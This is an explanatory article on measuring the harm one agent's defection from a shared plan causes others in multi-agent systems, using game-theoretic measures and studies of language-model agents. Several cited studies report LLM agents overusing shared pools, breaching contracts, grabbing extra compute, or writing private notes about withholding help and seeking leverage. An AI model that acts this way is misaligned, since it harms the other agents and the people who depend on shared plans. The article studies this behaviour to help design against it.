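# The costs one agent's defection from a shared plan imposes on others in multi-agent AI systems

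## Shared plans, defection and costs to others

A multi-agent system is a set of robots or programs, called agents, that observe their surroundings and choose their own actions in a shared environment. The agents usually have to share something that cannot serve all of them at once, such as a stretch of road, a warehouse aisle, the processors in a cluster, or a budget of calls to an outside service. Designers give them a plan for sharing it, or the agents agree on one, and each agent arranges its own work expecting the others to follow the plan. If one agent does not follow it, the others suffer part of the resulting harm.

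Four delivery robots must pass through a doorway wide enough for one. They are scheduled to cross in a fixed order, ten seconds apart, but the second robot stops in the doorway for thirty seconds. The first robot is already through and loses nothing. The third and fourth each arrive thirty seconds late. The doorway is the *shared resource*. The order and times of crossing are the *shared plan*, which is a schedule, quota or protocol that sets when and how much each agent may use the resource. The stop is a *deviation*, which is any departure from the shared plan, whatever its cause. The *external cost* of a deviation is the total loss it causes to agents other than the one that deviated, here sixty robot-seconds.

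If a wheel jammed, the stop was a fault. But if the robot stopped to scan a shelf label beside the door because it earns credit for scans, the stop was a *defection*, a deviation the agent chooses, usually because it gains by it. The agent's *private gain* is what it wins or loses by deviating, so it can be negative. The robots waiting behind lose the same thirty seconds in both cases, and may be unable to tell a fault from a defection.

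*When Agents Break Down in Multiagent Path Finding* (Fioravantes, Knop and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction. Multi-agent path finding (MAPF) is the problem of planning collision-free routes for many agents on one map. In the paper's version, a malfunctioning agent may be forced to wait an extra turn in place, while a healthy agent may do so to make the schedule workable again. Because some deviations are helpful, a system that punishes all of them would also punish agents for helping to repair the plan.

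Their examples also differ in who bears the loss. In the smallest, two robots have a two-turn schedule. One pauses for a turn, and the other meanwhile parks permanently at its destination, which lies on the first robot's only route. The robot that paused never arrives, but the other is on time, so the external cost is zero. In a larger example, three robots circulate through a triangle of junctions. One pauses for a turn, and the other two have to wait for it. All three then lose their right of way to cross traffic, and the makespan (the time until the last agent has finished) rises from nine turns to eleven. Both examples are worst cases, in which an adversary decides who goes first whenever two robots want the same spot.

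### Slack, and an early formal model

If the doorway plan had left thirty spare seconds after the second robot, no other robot would have been late. *Slack* is spare time or capacity that can absorb a deviation before it affects others. A *dense setting* has so little slack that one agent's deviation affects others.

Slack is easy to count in a model from Zlotkin and Rosenschein's 1996 paper, *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*. At most *m* agents can use a resource, such as a bridge or a communication line, in any unit of time. In each unit, an agent can use the resource, wait for it or do neither, and only waiting has a cost, which is 1. In the paper's example, *m* is 2. Agents 1 and 3 each need two units of use, agent 2 needs three, and the joint plan is as follows.

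| Time | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | use | use | wait |
| 1 | use | use | wait |
| 2 | finished | use | use |
| 3 | finished | finished | use |

The plan costs 2, all borne by agent 3. No plan can cost less, because all three agents need the resource during the first two units and one must wait in each. If agent 1 overruns by one unit and stays on at time 2, agent 3 has to wait one more unit, so the external cost is 1. If agent 2 overruns instead and stays on at time 3, it takes an empty place, so the external cost is 0. If agent 3 pushes in and takes agent 1's place at time 0, agent 1 bears the two units of waiting instead, so agent 3's private gain is 2 and the external cost is 2.

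Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that designers build their agents to keep explicit public commitments, with monitoring and, if necessary, enforcement. They also assume that agents have no money to compensate one another. They do not study deviations from shared plans. In practice, difficulties arise when agents cannot be relied on to keep their commitments.

### Timetables, quotas and access protocols

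A timetable sets when each agent uses a resource, and an agent deviates from it by arriving early, arriving late or staying too long. This usually affects the next agent immediately. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) describes a robot whose next position is blocked by a person, perhaps for maintenance. The robot detects that it cannot enter and waits until the person leaves or it receives a new plan. A robot blocked by another robot is in much the same situation.

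A quota fixes how much each agent may take, and an agent defects by taking more. This doesn't necessarily block anyone at the time. The typical case is a *common pool*, a shared resource where each withdrawal leaves less for the rest, so the loss may appear only later and in small amounts for everyone. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) studies language-model agents harvesting such a pool. It dates an agent's first defection to the round in which the agent first takes more than the sustainable harvest divided by the number of agents. In a version where a boss has power over the workers, workers running on GPT-4o and GPT-5 kept to their share until the twelfth and last round, while those running on o4-mini exceeded it in about the first or second.

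An access protocol sets the conditions for starting and stopping use of a resource, but not the times or amounts of use. The most common is a lock, in which an agent marks a file or machine as taken and the others wait until it removes the mark. A *lease* is permission to use a resource, and it expires unless the agent renews it. Agents deviate by keeping a lock too long, never releasing it, or bypassing it.

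All of these occurred at the software company Cursor, whose coding agents at first claimed their tasks through one shared file with a lock on it. Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) that agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, failed while holding them, and sometimes changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. Lin doesn't break down the slowdown by cause, and adds that the lock was a bottleneck even when it worked correctly, so deviations can explain only part of it.

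### Why the best plan may not hold

Suppose two agents, A and B, share a pool of processor hours, and each can keep to its quota or exceed it. The payoffs here are invented.

| | B keeps to its quota | B exceeds its quota |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to its quota | A 6, B 6 | A 3, B 8 |
| A exceeds its quota | A 8, B 3 | A 4, B 4 |

The group does best when both agents keep to the quota, for a total payoff of 12. But if A exceeds the quota while B keeps to it, A's payoff rises from 6 to 8 and B's falls from 6 to 3. B then gets 4 if it also exceeds the quota and 3 if it doesn't. When both exceed it, the total is only 8, but the outcome is an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own.

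*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) tests language models with a ten-player game that has this structure. Each player takes between 0 and 10 units from a pool of 100 and keeps them. The game then triples whatever is left and divides it equally among all ten players. Taking a unit earns the taker 1 but reduces every player's share by 0.3, so the taker gains 0.7 overall and the other nine lose a combined 2.7. If nobody takes anything, each player ends with 30. If one player takes 10 and the rest take nothing, that player ends with 37 and the others with 27 each. If all ten take 10, each ends with 10.

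Some shared plans do not have this weakness. If two robots enter a doorway together, they jam and both lose, so a robot that expects the other to go first does best to wait. *Game-Theoretic Approach for Non-Cooperative Planning* (Jordán and Onaindia, 2015) analyses self-interested agents whose plans clash over a common resource. Each can delay an action, which lowers its benefit, or switch to another plan. Where either agent could give way, both schedules can be equilibria. The paper's method for finding one favours whichever agent comes first in the calculation, so Jordán and Onaindia randomise the order. An agreed order of crossing can therefore hold without enforcement, but it does not stop a robot already in the doorway from lingering there when it gains by doing so.

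### One defector or general overuse

In the cases so far, one agent breaks a plan that the others keep. Much of the published evidence on language-model agents concerns a different failure, in which there is no plan for using a resource and every agent overuses it.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents can deplete a shared resource without defecting from any plan. Four copies of one model drew electricity from a shared reserve that replenished itself. Each had instructions to keep its own supply running. They had no shared plan or quota, could not communicate and could not see one another's withdrawals. While demand stayed at or below the reserve's peak rate of replacement, all three model families tested preserved it. When demand was 1.2 times that rate, the agents' early requests averaged 1.21 times peak replacement across the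 families, and the reserve fell below its most productive level by rounds five to seven. Self-interest alone does not explain this, because the reserve survived in a benchmark calculation where each agent served only itself but gave later rounds nearly full weight. The models acted as if they gave later rounds less weight than that.

One agent's defection can do far less damage than defection by everyone. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a shared pool from which a defector takes twice as much as a cooperator. After each harvest, the remaining stock *S* grows to *S* + 2*S*(1 − *S*/*k*), up to the capacity *k*. If everyone cooperates, a full pool refills every round, but a single round in which everyone defects empties it permanently. For one persistent defector among four agents, the same rule implies that the stock declines and settles at about 44% of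 capacity, compared with about 99% for one among a hundred. Persistent defectors cause the pool to die out only if they make up at least a third of the agents.

One defector can do much more harm where it can take more of a shared resource. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) made one agent in four uncooperative in GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents discuss and then harvest a renewable common pool that collapses if they overuse it. With GPT-4.1-mini, the pool lasted all twelve rounds when everyone cooperated and 5.2 rounds on average with the uncooperative agent present. Only the two GPT models in their table had this stable baseline, although the abstract presents it as a general result. Without a planted defector, the pool lasted eight rounds with Llama 3.3 70B. With Mistral-7B it lasted one round whether or not a defector was present,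 so those runs provide almost no evidence about the harm one defector causes.

A single defector and general overuse call for different remedies. To deal with one defector, a designer can cap what each agent takes, identify the defector, and penalise or exclude it. When every agent overuses the resource, excluding one doesn't stop the others, and the agents need a shared plan that they currently lack. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, argues more broadly that individually well-behaved agents can still produce unsafe outcomes when they share finite compute, codebases or databases. It is a position paper with a research agenda, and it applies mainly to general overuse.

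### The economists' version of the problem

Economists call a cost that falls on an uninvolved party an externality. Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*, described someone who, while serving a paying customer, harms third parties who cannot enforce compensation. One of his examples is a landowner whose game preserve lets rabbits overrun the neighbour's land. His best-known remedy is a charge on the activity. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that the harm is reciprocal, since protecting the neighbour harms the landowner. He argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the two would agree on the most valuable arrangement whoever was liable, but he called this condition very unrealistic. Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, used evidence from irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world to challenge the presumption that governments always manage shared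 resources better than their users do. The remedy associated with her work is rules that the users make and police themselves.

A designer first has to measure how much a deviation harms the other agents and find out why an agent would deviate. The designer can then set limits that no agent can exceed and charge agents for any harm they cause within those limits. The remaining steps are to detect the deviations that occur anyway, penalise them, repair the plan, and test the whole system with one agent that deviates on purpose.

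## Measuring what one deviation costs the other agents

To measure how much a deviation harms the other agents, a designer compares two runs of the same system, one in which every agent follows the shared plan and one in which a single agent deviates. All other conditions are the same, including the map, the jobs, the times at which requests arrive and, in a simulation, the random numbers. The designer then adds up the other agents' losses and compares the total with the deviator's gain.

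Write *i* for the agent that deviates and *u*ⱼ for the payoff of any agent *j*. Then:

external cost = Σ [*u*ⱼ(baseline run) − *u*ⱼ(deviation run)], over every agent *j* except *i*

private gain = *u*ᵢ(deviation run) − *u*ᵢ(baseline run)

If the records show costs, such as minutes of delay, instead of payoffs, the two terms in each line swap places. The group's net loss is the external cost minus the private gain. If the others lose 5 and the deviator gains 8, the group is 3 better off, and the designer should probably ask why the plan ruled that action out.

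The subtraction needs a common unit. For the robot that stopped in a doorway to scan a shelf label, someone has to decide how many robot-seconds of delay a scan is worth, which simulation can't determine. The sum can also hide losses, because some agents may benefit from another's deviation, and their gains cancel part of what the rest lose. For instance, a robot may find an aisle empty because its neighbour is late. The largest loss to any single agent is therefore worth reporting next to the total.

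The designer also has to decide how the other agents behave in the deviation run. If they keep following the plan, the comparison isolates what the one agent did. If they reroute, cut back or start defecting themselves, the figure includes their reaction. Assuming they follow the plan becomes unrealistic once enough agents have left it. *Fault Tolerant Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2020) measures this threshold with the defection index, the smallest number of defectors that makes the other players want to change their own actions. It applies to games where a player's payoff depends only on how many others choose each action, which is roughly true of a queue or a common pool.

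### Choosing the baseline

A designer could compare the deviation with the shared plan, the selfish equilibrium (where every agent does what is best for itself), or the best outcome the group could reach. The choice of baseline can change whether the deviation appears to harm or help the other agents.

The ten-player game from the previous section triples whatever the players leave in the pool and divides it equally. If a plan allows each player to take 2 units and all keep to it, each ends with 26. If one player takes 10 instead, that player ends with 31.6 and the other nine with 23.6 each.

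| Baseline | Payoff of each of the nine others in the baseline | External cost |
|---|---|---|
| The plan: everyone takes 2 | 26 | 21.6 |
| The selfish equilibrium: everyone takes 10 | 10 | −122.4 |
| The best outcome: nobody takes anything | 30 | 57.6 |

The plan is the right baseline for judging the deviator, because the other agents relied on it. The deviator gained 5.6 units, and the others lost 21.6 because of it. Using the figure of 57.6 would mean blaming the deviator for 36 units that the plan had already given up. The selfish equilibrium is useful for deciding whether the plan is still worth keeping with a defector in the group. Here it clearly is, since the nine who comply are far better off than they would be with no plan. The best outcome is mainly useful for comparing one plan with another.

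The gap between the last two baselines can be large. In *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games*, Koutsoupias and Christodoulou study games where players choose among resources that slow down as more players use them. When delay rises linearly with use, the average delay in the worst selfish equilibrium can be 5/2 times the lowest possible average. An outcome with an average delay of 5 would then be five times the optimum of 1 but only twice the equilibrium of 2.5, so anyone quoting a ratio should name the baseline.

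### A timetable

Five robots are scheduled to pass through a doorway, one per turn, in turns 1 to 5. The first stops in the doorway for three extra turns. The other four cross in turns 5 to 8 instead of 2 to 5, so each is three turns late and the external cost is 12 robot-turns. The first robot's own three-turn delay counts as a loss in its private gain.

Suppose the plan leaves one empty turn between robots, so that they cross in turns 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. After the same stop, the second robot crosses in turn 5, two turns late, and the third crosses in turn 6, one turn late. The last two are on time. The external cost falls to 3 robot-turns.

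In general, if the stop lasts *d* turns and the plan leaves *s* empty turns between robots, the *m*-th robot behind the one that stopped is late by

max(0, *d* − *m*·*s*)

turns. Slack works much better against short stops than long ones. If the first robot stops for six turns instead of three, the external cost in the tight plan doubles to 24. In the plan with slack it rises from 3 to 14, nearly five times as much, because the longer stop reaches more robots as well as delaying each one more.

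The external cost leaves out the delay that slack itself adds, so a designer who minimises only external cost will keep adding slack. Here, slack moves the planned finish from turn 5 to turn 9. Even with the three-turn stop, the tight plan finishes in turn 8, earlier than the loose plan does when nothing goes wrong. With the stop, the four followers lose 12 robot-turns against the original tight timetable under the tight plan and 13 under the loose plan. The loose plan is better only if the harm comes from missing a promised time, for example when a lorry is waiting for each robot at a booked hour.

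The rule assumes that the robots keep their order, that each crosses as soon as it can, and that waiting robots don't block others. The last assumption often fails in multi-agent path finding, where a waiting robot can block a junction and one short pause can delay robots well beyond the doorway.

### A queue

A server can handle 10 requests a second. If requests arrive at random and take randomly varying times to serve, the standard formula gives a mean delay, including time in service, of 1/(10 − load) seconds, where load is the number of requests arriving per second. The other agents send all the planned load, and one agent that should send nothing adds one request a second. The external cost is the others' load multiplied by the rise in mean delay, in request-seconds for every second the excess lasts.

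| Others' load | Mean delay before | Mean delay after | Cost to the others | Delay of the extra requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.17 s | 0.20 s | 0.13 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.50 s | 1.00 s | 4 | 1 |

The same misbehaviour adds thirty times as much delay to the other agents' requests at load 8 as at load 4. The deviator's own share of the added delay falls from 60% at load 4 to 20% at load 8, so an agent that monitors only its own delay misses more of the harm when the server is busier.

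A common shortcut is to multiply the slope of the delay curve at the current load by the size of the deviation. At load 8 this gives a cost of 2, half the true figure, because the curve steepens as load increases. At load 9, one more request a second brings the server to its limit, and the queue grows for as long as the excess continues.

Queueing theorists have a similar measure with a different baseline. *Externalities in queues as stochastic processes* (2022) measures the total waiting time other customers would save if one extra customer needed no service. Applied to agents, this counts all of an agent's use against it, including the part the plan allowed. The paper also has a variant that suits quotas better, in which a customer brings two tasks and the measure is the waiting time the others would save if the customer gave up only the second. The first task represents the permitted use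 and the second represents the excess.

The saving is random because it depends on who arrives next. An extra request may delay nobody if the server is about to fall idle, but the same request a moment later may hold up a long line. The table gives averages, and a designer measuring a real queue would need many paired runs to see the spread. *Regulation of a single-server queue with customers who dynamically choose their service* (2020) uses the expected value of this kind of loss to set a price for service.

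### A renewable pool

Five agents share a pool of 100 units. Each takes 10 a month, and the remainder then doubles, up to a limit of 100. The plan is stable because the 50 units left each month grow back to 100, but then one agent starts taking 15.

The monthly harvest is now 55. The stock at the start of each of the first four months is 100, 90, 70 and 30. In the fourth month, the agents ask for more than the pool holds and empty it. If the last 30 units go to the agents in proportion to their requests, the deviator gets 8.2 and the other four share 21.8.

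Over twelve months, the deviator collects 53.2 units instead of the 120 it would have collected under the plan. The other four agents together collect 141.8 instead of 480. The external cost is 338.2 and the private gain is −66.8, so the deviator loses as well. The result is quite different over a shorter period.

| Months counted | Private gain | External cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 13.2 | 18.2 |
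| 5 | 3.2 | 58.2 |
| 6 | −6.8 | 98.2 |
| 12 | −66.8 | 338.2 |

The deviator comes out ahead only if it counts results over five months or fewer. This cutoff depends slightly on who gets the last units. If the deviator reached the pool first in month four and took a full 15, it would break even at six months.

The case in the top row is the most likely to mislead a designer. Every other agent receives its full 10 units in each of the first three months, so a test that stops there shows no external cost, even though the pool is one harvest away from collapse. A test of a renewable resource has to run long enough for the damage to reach the other agents, or put a value on the stock left at the end.

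The other agents' response matters even more. Suppose the deviator takes 15 units in the first month only and then returns to 10. If everyone follows the plan from then on, the stock still falls from 100 to 90, 80, 60 and 20, and the pool is empty in the fifth month. The others then lose 304 units over the year because of a single excess of 5, about nine-tenths of what they lose to the persistent deviator. But if the group takes 40 units instead of 50 in the second month, 50 remain, the stock returns to 100, and the plan can resume. If the five agents share that cut equally, each gives up 2 units, so the external cost to the other four is 8.

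Both figures are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about the other agents. The first is the harm when the others keep to a fixed quota without looking at the stock, and the second is the harm when they notice and adjust at once. Reporting an external cost for this kind of resource is not much use without stating which response is assumed.

### The price of malice

The comparisons so far apply only to a known system and a known deviation. Game theorists have looked for more general measures of how vulnerable a whole class of systems is.

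In *When Selfish Meets Evil*, Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006) introduced the *price of malice*, which compares a group of selfish players that includes some saboteurs with the equilibrium that selfish players reach without saboteurs. They call the saboteurs Byzantine players, a term from distributed computing for participants that may behave in any way. Here, these players try to raise everyone else's costs and don't care about their own.

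With *b* Byzantine players, let PoB(*b*) be the other players' total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost the group could achieve through full cooperation. The price of malice is then PoB(*b*)/PoB(0). A value of 1 means that the Byzantine players make no difference to the others' worst-equilibrium cost, and a value of 2 means that they double it. PoB(0) is the better-known price of anarchy, the ratio that Koutsoupias and Christodoulou calculated. As in the external-cost formula, the total excludes the Byzantine players' own costs, because otherwise a Byzantine player could raise the figure without limit by harming itself.

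Moscibroda and colleagues apply this to a network of *n* computers arranged in a grid. Each owner either pays 1 for antivirus software or risks a loss of *L*. A virus starts at a random computer and spreads to every unprotected computer it can reach through other unprotected ones. The owner of a computer in a connected cluster of *k* unprotected computers therefore expects to lose *L*·*k*/*n*. The Byzantine players falsely claim to have installed the software.

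Suppose a network has 10,000 computers in 100 columns of 100, with *L* = 100, and every second column is protected. Each unprotected column is a cluster of 100, so each computer in it has an expected loss of 1, equal to the price of the software, and nobody gains by changing. The network's total cost is 10,000. One liar in a protected column joins the columns on either side into a cluster of 201. This raises the expected loss of each of the 200 ordinary computers in that cluster from 1 to 2.01, so the liar's external cost is 202, or about 2% of the total.

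Ten liars in neighbouring protected columns impose an external cost of 11,110, which is 55 times the cost of one liar. They join eleven columns into a single cluster of 1,110 computers. The larger cluster is more likely to catch the virus, and more computers are infected when it does. Moscibroda and colleagues prove that the price of malice grows in this way in general. If the other players don't know about the liars, and there are fewer than *L*/2 − 1 of them, it is of the order of 1 + *b*²/*L* + *b*³/(*sL*), where *s* is the number of selfish players. In the example with ten liars, this comes to about 2.

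The result changes if the selfish players know how many liars there are but not where they are, and prepare for the worst arrangement. More of them then buy the software, and the group may end up better off than if it had never feared a liar. Moscibroda and colleagues call this the fear factor. They prove only a lower bound on the price of malice in this case, √π/48 or about 0.037. This rules out an improvement of more than about 27 times, but it doesn't establish that any improvement occurs.

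Traffic models provide better evidence. In *Congestion games with malicious players*, Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou (2009) found cases where a malicious player takes over part of the traffic and the remaining selfish players do better than before. They call this the windfall of malice.

*Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (Gairing, 2008) gives an example in which three players share six resources, and the delay on each resource equals the number of players using it. Each player can take a short route over two resources or a long route over three. If all take the short route, no two players use the same resource and each has a delay of 2. If all take the long route, each has a delay of 5. A player who switches alone from the long route to the short one still has a delay of 5, so all taking the long route is an equilibrium. This changes if each player has a small probability *p* of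 being malicious, in which case it loads all six resources. The extra load falls on three resources of the long route but only two of the short one, so the long route is no longer an equilibrium. The selfish players then settle on the short route, with an expected delay of 2 + 4*p*.

The worst equilibrium has improved by a factor of almost 5/2. But compared with a shared plan in which all three players take the short route, the possibility of malice adds 4*p* to each player's cost and improves nothing. The threat of malice helps here only because it moves the players away from an equilibrium that a decent plan would have avoided anyway. Designers should be cautious about treating either result as a reason to tolerate bad actors.

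Gairing also shows that the price of malice grows in proportion to the expected number of malicious players if every player is equally likely to be malicious and delay rises linearly with use. His bounds put the price between 1.2 and 1.6 when one malicious player is expected, and between about 4.8 and 5.9 when ten are. This growth is much slower than in the virus game, where harm rises with the square of the number of liars because each liar enlarges a cluster that the others have already enlarged.

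Moscibroda and colleagues conclude that the two ratios call for different remedies. When the price of anarchy is large, the designer should use taxes or payments, because selfish players respond to incentives. Byzantine players don't, so when the price of malice is large, the designer has to keep them out or limit what they can do.

### The cost of malice

Chakrabarty, Karande and Sangwan (2009), in *The Effect of Malice on Social Optimum in Linear Load Balancing Games*, use the best possible outcome as their baseline. One unit of traffic travels between two points over several parallel links. A malicious player controls a fraction α of the traffic and tries to slow the rest, which a coordinator routes to keep its delay low. The *cost of malice* is the delay of the coordinated traffic divided by the delay the same share of traffic would have if the coordinator controlled everything.

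If delay on each link rises linearly with traffic, the cost of malice is at most 1 + α/2, where α is the malicious player's share of the traffic. A saboteur with a tenth of the traffic can therefore slow the rest by no more than 5%. Chakrabarty and colleagues also show that the malicious player can do the most harm by routing its traffic selfishly, so in this setting a designer who has prepared for selfish agents needs no further preparation for hostile ones.

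The proof of the bound is more useful to a designer than the bound itself, because it shows that the bound holds if compliant agents just keep to the plan. The coordinator in the proof takes the best plan for all the traffic and scales it down to the part it still controls, keeping the proportions on each link the same and not reacting to the saboteur.

The other agents can often reduce the harm from a deviation by changing their own behavior. Suppose one link always takes 1 second and another takes 10 seconds multiplied by the fraction of traffic on it. The best plan sends 95% of the traffic over the first link and 5% over the second. A saboteur who controls 20% of the traffic sends all of it over the second link. The other agents are about 10% slower than under the best plan if they keep their 95/5 split, but less than 3% slower if they move all their traffic to the first link.

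Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that these reassuring numbers no longer hold if the network has even one extra path running through all the links. The saboteur can send its traffic along that path and slow every link at once, so the cost of malice grows in proportion to the number of links. The measure also counts only harm from bad routing, not harm from sending too much traffic, because its baseline includes the saboteur's traffic, routed considerately. With a single link there is only one route, so the cost of malice is exactly 1 whatever the saboteur does. The server in the queue example would therefore score 1, even though an extra request a second doubled everyone's delay.

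### t-immunity

A third approach sets a standard for the plan to meet. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, call a set of strategies *t-immune* if no group of up to *t* players can leave any other player worse off by deviating, whatever the group does. In symbols, with σ for the plan, *T* for the deviators and τ for what they do instead:

*u*ᵢ(σ for everyone outside *T*, τ for *T*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(σ), for every player *i* outside *T*

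A plan is 1-immune if no single agent's deviation leaves any other agent worse off than under the plan. The external cost of any single deviation from such a plan is therefore zero or less.

A plan can be an equilibrium even if one agent's deviation would badly hurt the others. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Halpern (2008) gives the example of a group at a bargaining table. If everyone stays, each gets 2. Anyone who leaves gets 1, and those who remain then get 0. No player or group of players gains by leaving, so staying is a very strong equilibrium. Yet if one of ten players leaves by mistake, it loses 1 and the other nine lose 18 between them. A designer who checks only that no agent has a reason to deviate will approve this plan. Abraham and colleagues call a plan *k-resilient* if no group of up to *k* players can gain by deviating. A plan for a shared resource needs some resilience of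 this kind and some protection for the other agents when one deviates anyway.

Strict immunity usually can't be achieved where agents share a scarce resource. The doorway plan with one empty turn isn't 1-immune, because a three-turn stop still makes two robots late. No finite number of empty turns would make the plan 1-immune if a robot could stop permanently. Halpern notes that strategies with both properties don't exist in general, although they can exist when a trusted third party coordinates the players.

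Versions that allow some loss are more practical. *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) allows each player outside the deviating group to lose up to an amount *r*, and *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) uses a similar allowance, ε. Suppose no robot can stop in the doorway for more than three turns. With one empty turn between robots, a single stop delays each other robot by at most two turns, so *r* is 2. Without the empty turns, *r* is 3. A designer can promise each agent's owner a limit of this form in advance, but cannot promise a total. *Gamu Blue* (2024) presents a practical tool for equilibria of this family.

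The phrase "whatever the group does" covers only what the system allows the group to do. In the doorway example, immunity came entirely from the three-turn maximum. Immunity therefore depends partly on the limits the system sets for the agents, so a plan can become immune without any change to the schedule.

### What worst-case ratios hide

The price of malice is based on the worst equilibrium of the worst system in a class, so a particular system may do far better. *Game-Theoretic and Algorithmic Analyses of Multi-Agent Routing under Crossing Costs* (Hanaka, Melissinos and Ono, 2026) studies a model in which agents choose routes through a network and incur costs for potential head-on encounters. The best equilibrium is always as good as the best possible outcome, but the ratio of the worst equilibrium's cost to the lowest possible cost has no upper limit. That unbounded ratio matters little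 in practice if a plan puts the agents in the best equilibrium and they stay there.

The price of malice divides the worst case with saboteurs by the worst case without them. These two cases may come from different systems, so the ratio may also fail to describe what would happen to any one system if a saboteur joined it.

Ratios also don't show the size of a loss. In the queue example, the extra request multiplies the mean delay by 1.2 at load 4 and by 2 at load 8, but the loss in request-seconds is thirty times larger at load 8. A ratio of totals doesn't show how the loss is spread among agents either. Four robots that are each three turns late have the same total delay as one robot that is twelve turns late and misses its battery charge.

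Some systems have no stable state to put in the ratio. Moscibroda and colleagues show that two Byzantine players who keep changing their announcements can stop the virus game from ever settling. Gairing shows that even deciding whether a congestion game with malicious players has an equilibrium without randomised choices is NP-complete, which in practice means no known method is fast for large cases. Comparing two simulated runs avoids these problems because it needs no equilibrium. The ratios are still useful early in a design, for instance as a warning that harm will grow with the square of the number of bad actors, but the two-run comparison is better evidence for a system that already exists.

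### When two agents deviate at once

The two-run comparison becomes ambiguous when a second agent also deviates from the plan. Suppose other agents send 6 requests a second to the server, agent A adds 2, and agent B adds 1. The mean delay rises from 0.25 seconds to 1 second, which adds 4.5 request-seconds of delay per second for the other agents.

The others would have lost 1.5 if only A had deviated and 0.5 if only B had. Those losses add up to 2, which leaves more than half of the harm unattributed. The designer could instead start from the run with both deviators and remove one at a time. Removing A reduces the others' loss by 4 and removing B reduces it by 3, for a total of 7, which is more than they lost.

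A reasonable solution is to average the harm each agent adds over the two possible orders of arrival. A adds 1.5 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its share is 2.75. B adds 0.5 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its share is 1.75. The shares add up to the total harm of 4.5. This is the Shapley value, a standard rule in cooperative game theory for dividing a joint total. It requires a run for every combination of deviators, which means four runs for two agents and 1,024 for ten. When that is too many, dividing the harm in proportion to each agent's excess is a fair approximation in this example, giving 3 for A and 1.5 for B.

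The harms from two deviations can overlap as well as compound. In the tight doorway plan, if the first robot blocks the door for three turns while the second robot, whose turn is next, leaves to scan a shelf, the last three robots are each three turns late, a loss of 9 robot-turns. Removing either deviation and keeping the other would leave them just as late, so a measure that removes one deviation at a time attributes none of their delay to either deviator. Averaging over the two orders in which the deviations can be added attributes 4.5 robot-turns to each deviator, because whichever deviation is added first causes all of the delay and the other adds none.

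Deviators may also harm each other, as when A and B slow each other's requests by sending extra ones. The simplest approach is to record this harm separately and leave it out of the total being divided, since the agents that kept to the plan have the stronger claim.

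## Finding out why an agent would leave the plan

A designer who knows how much a deviation harms other agents can judge how much effort preventing the next one is worth. How to prevent it depends on the cause, and deviations in systems of language-model agents have four main possible causes. The agent may gain by deviating, it may misunderstand or mishandle the protocol, its own instructions may conflict with the plan, or the agents may reason so much alike that they all leave the plan together.

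The record of a single run rarely shows why an agent left the plan, because a robot that lingers in a doorway looks the same whatever its reason. A designer can learn more by changing one thing, running the system again and seeing whether the agent still deviates. The designer can change the payoff to test for private gain, restate or simplify the rule to test for a misunderstanding, and swap in other models or give the agents different information to test for similar reasoning. Checking for a conflict of instructions doesn't require a new run, since anyone who has both the plan and the agent's instructions can compare them.

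In an invented example, a coding agent may hold a shared test machine for ten minutes at a time, but it overstays in 40 of 100 runs. The designer removes the bonus the agent earns for extra tests, and it overstays in 37. This drop means little, because two batches of 100 runs can easily differ by seven even when nothing has changed. The designer then restores the bonus and changes the rule from "release the machine promptly" to "release the machine after ten minutes". The agent now overstays in only 5 runs, so the vague wording caused most of the problem. If neither change had worked alone, it would have been worth trying both together, since causes can combine.

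It takes less work to read what the agents write before they act. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tests agents on tasks where they lose nothing by helping each other, and examines 8,807 private notes from 45 runs for explicit talk of withholding or leverage. OpenAI's o3 used such language in 39.3% of its notes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. GPT-4.1-mini used it in only 0.3% of its notes but still got poor results, which the paper attributes to a lack of competence.

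*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) has language models act as customers and suppliers under contracts they can break. In a preliminary analysis that relied partly on a language model, 93.6% of the customers' breaches and 55.6% of the suppliers' appeared deliberate. A remedy aimed only at deliberate breaches would therefore miss many of the suppliers' breaches.

An agent's written reasoning is a good source of hypotheses, but they still need to be tested. o3's notes suggest it was bargaining in a task where sharing already had no downside, so trying to reduce the downside would not have helped.

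### When the agent gains by deviating

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had five agents compete for a server with 20 teraflops of computing power. In each of five rounds, every agent asked for between 2 and 8 teraflops. If the requests totaled 20 or less, each agent got what it asked for. Otherwise the server multiplied every request by (20/total)², so every agent got less than it asked for.

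An equal share is 4. If one agent asks for 8 while the others ask for 4, the total is 24 and the server cuts every request to 69% of its size. The agent that asked for 8 gets 5.6, a private gain of about 1.6. The other four get 2.8 each, an external cost of about 4.9 in total. An agent that cares only about its own computing power does best by asking for 8 whatever the others do. If all five do so, each gets 2.

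Huang and colleagues tried three prompts. One ranked the agent's own task above avoiding the cuts, one reversed that order, and one gave both goals without ranking them. The last two led to less overuse than the first, but none eliminated it. Some agents kept their requests high and counted on the others to cut back.

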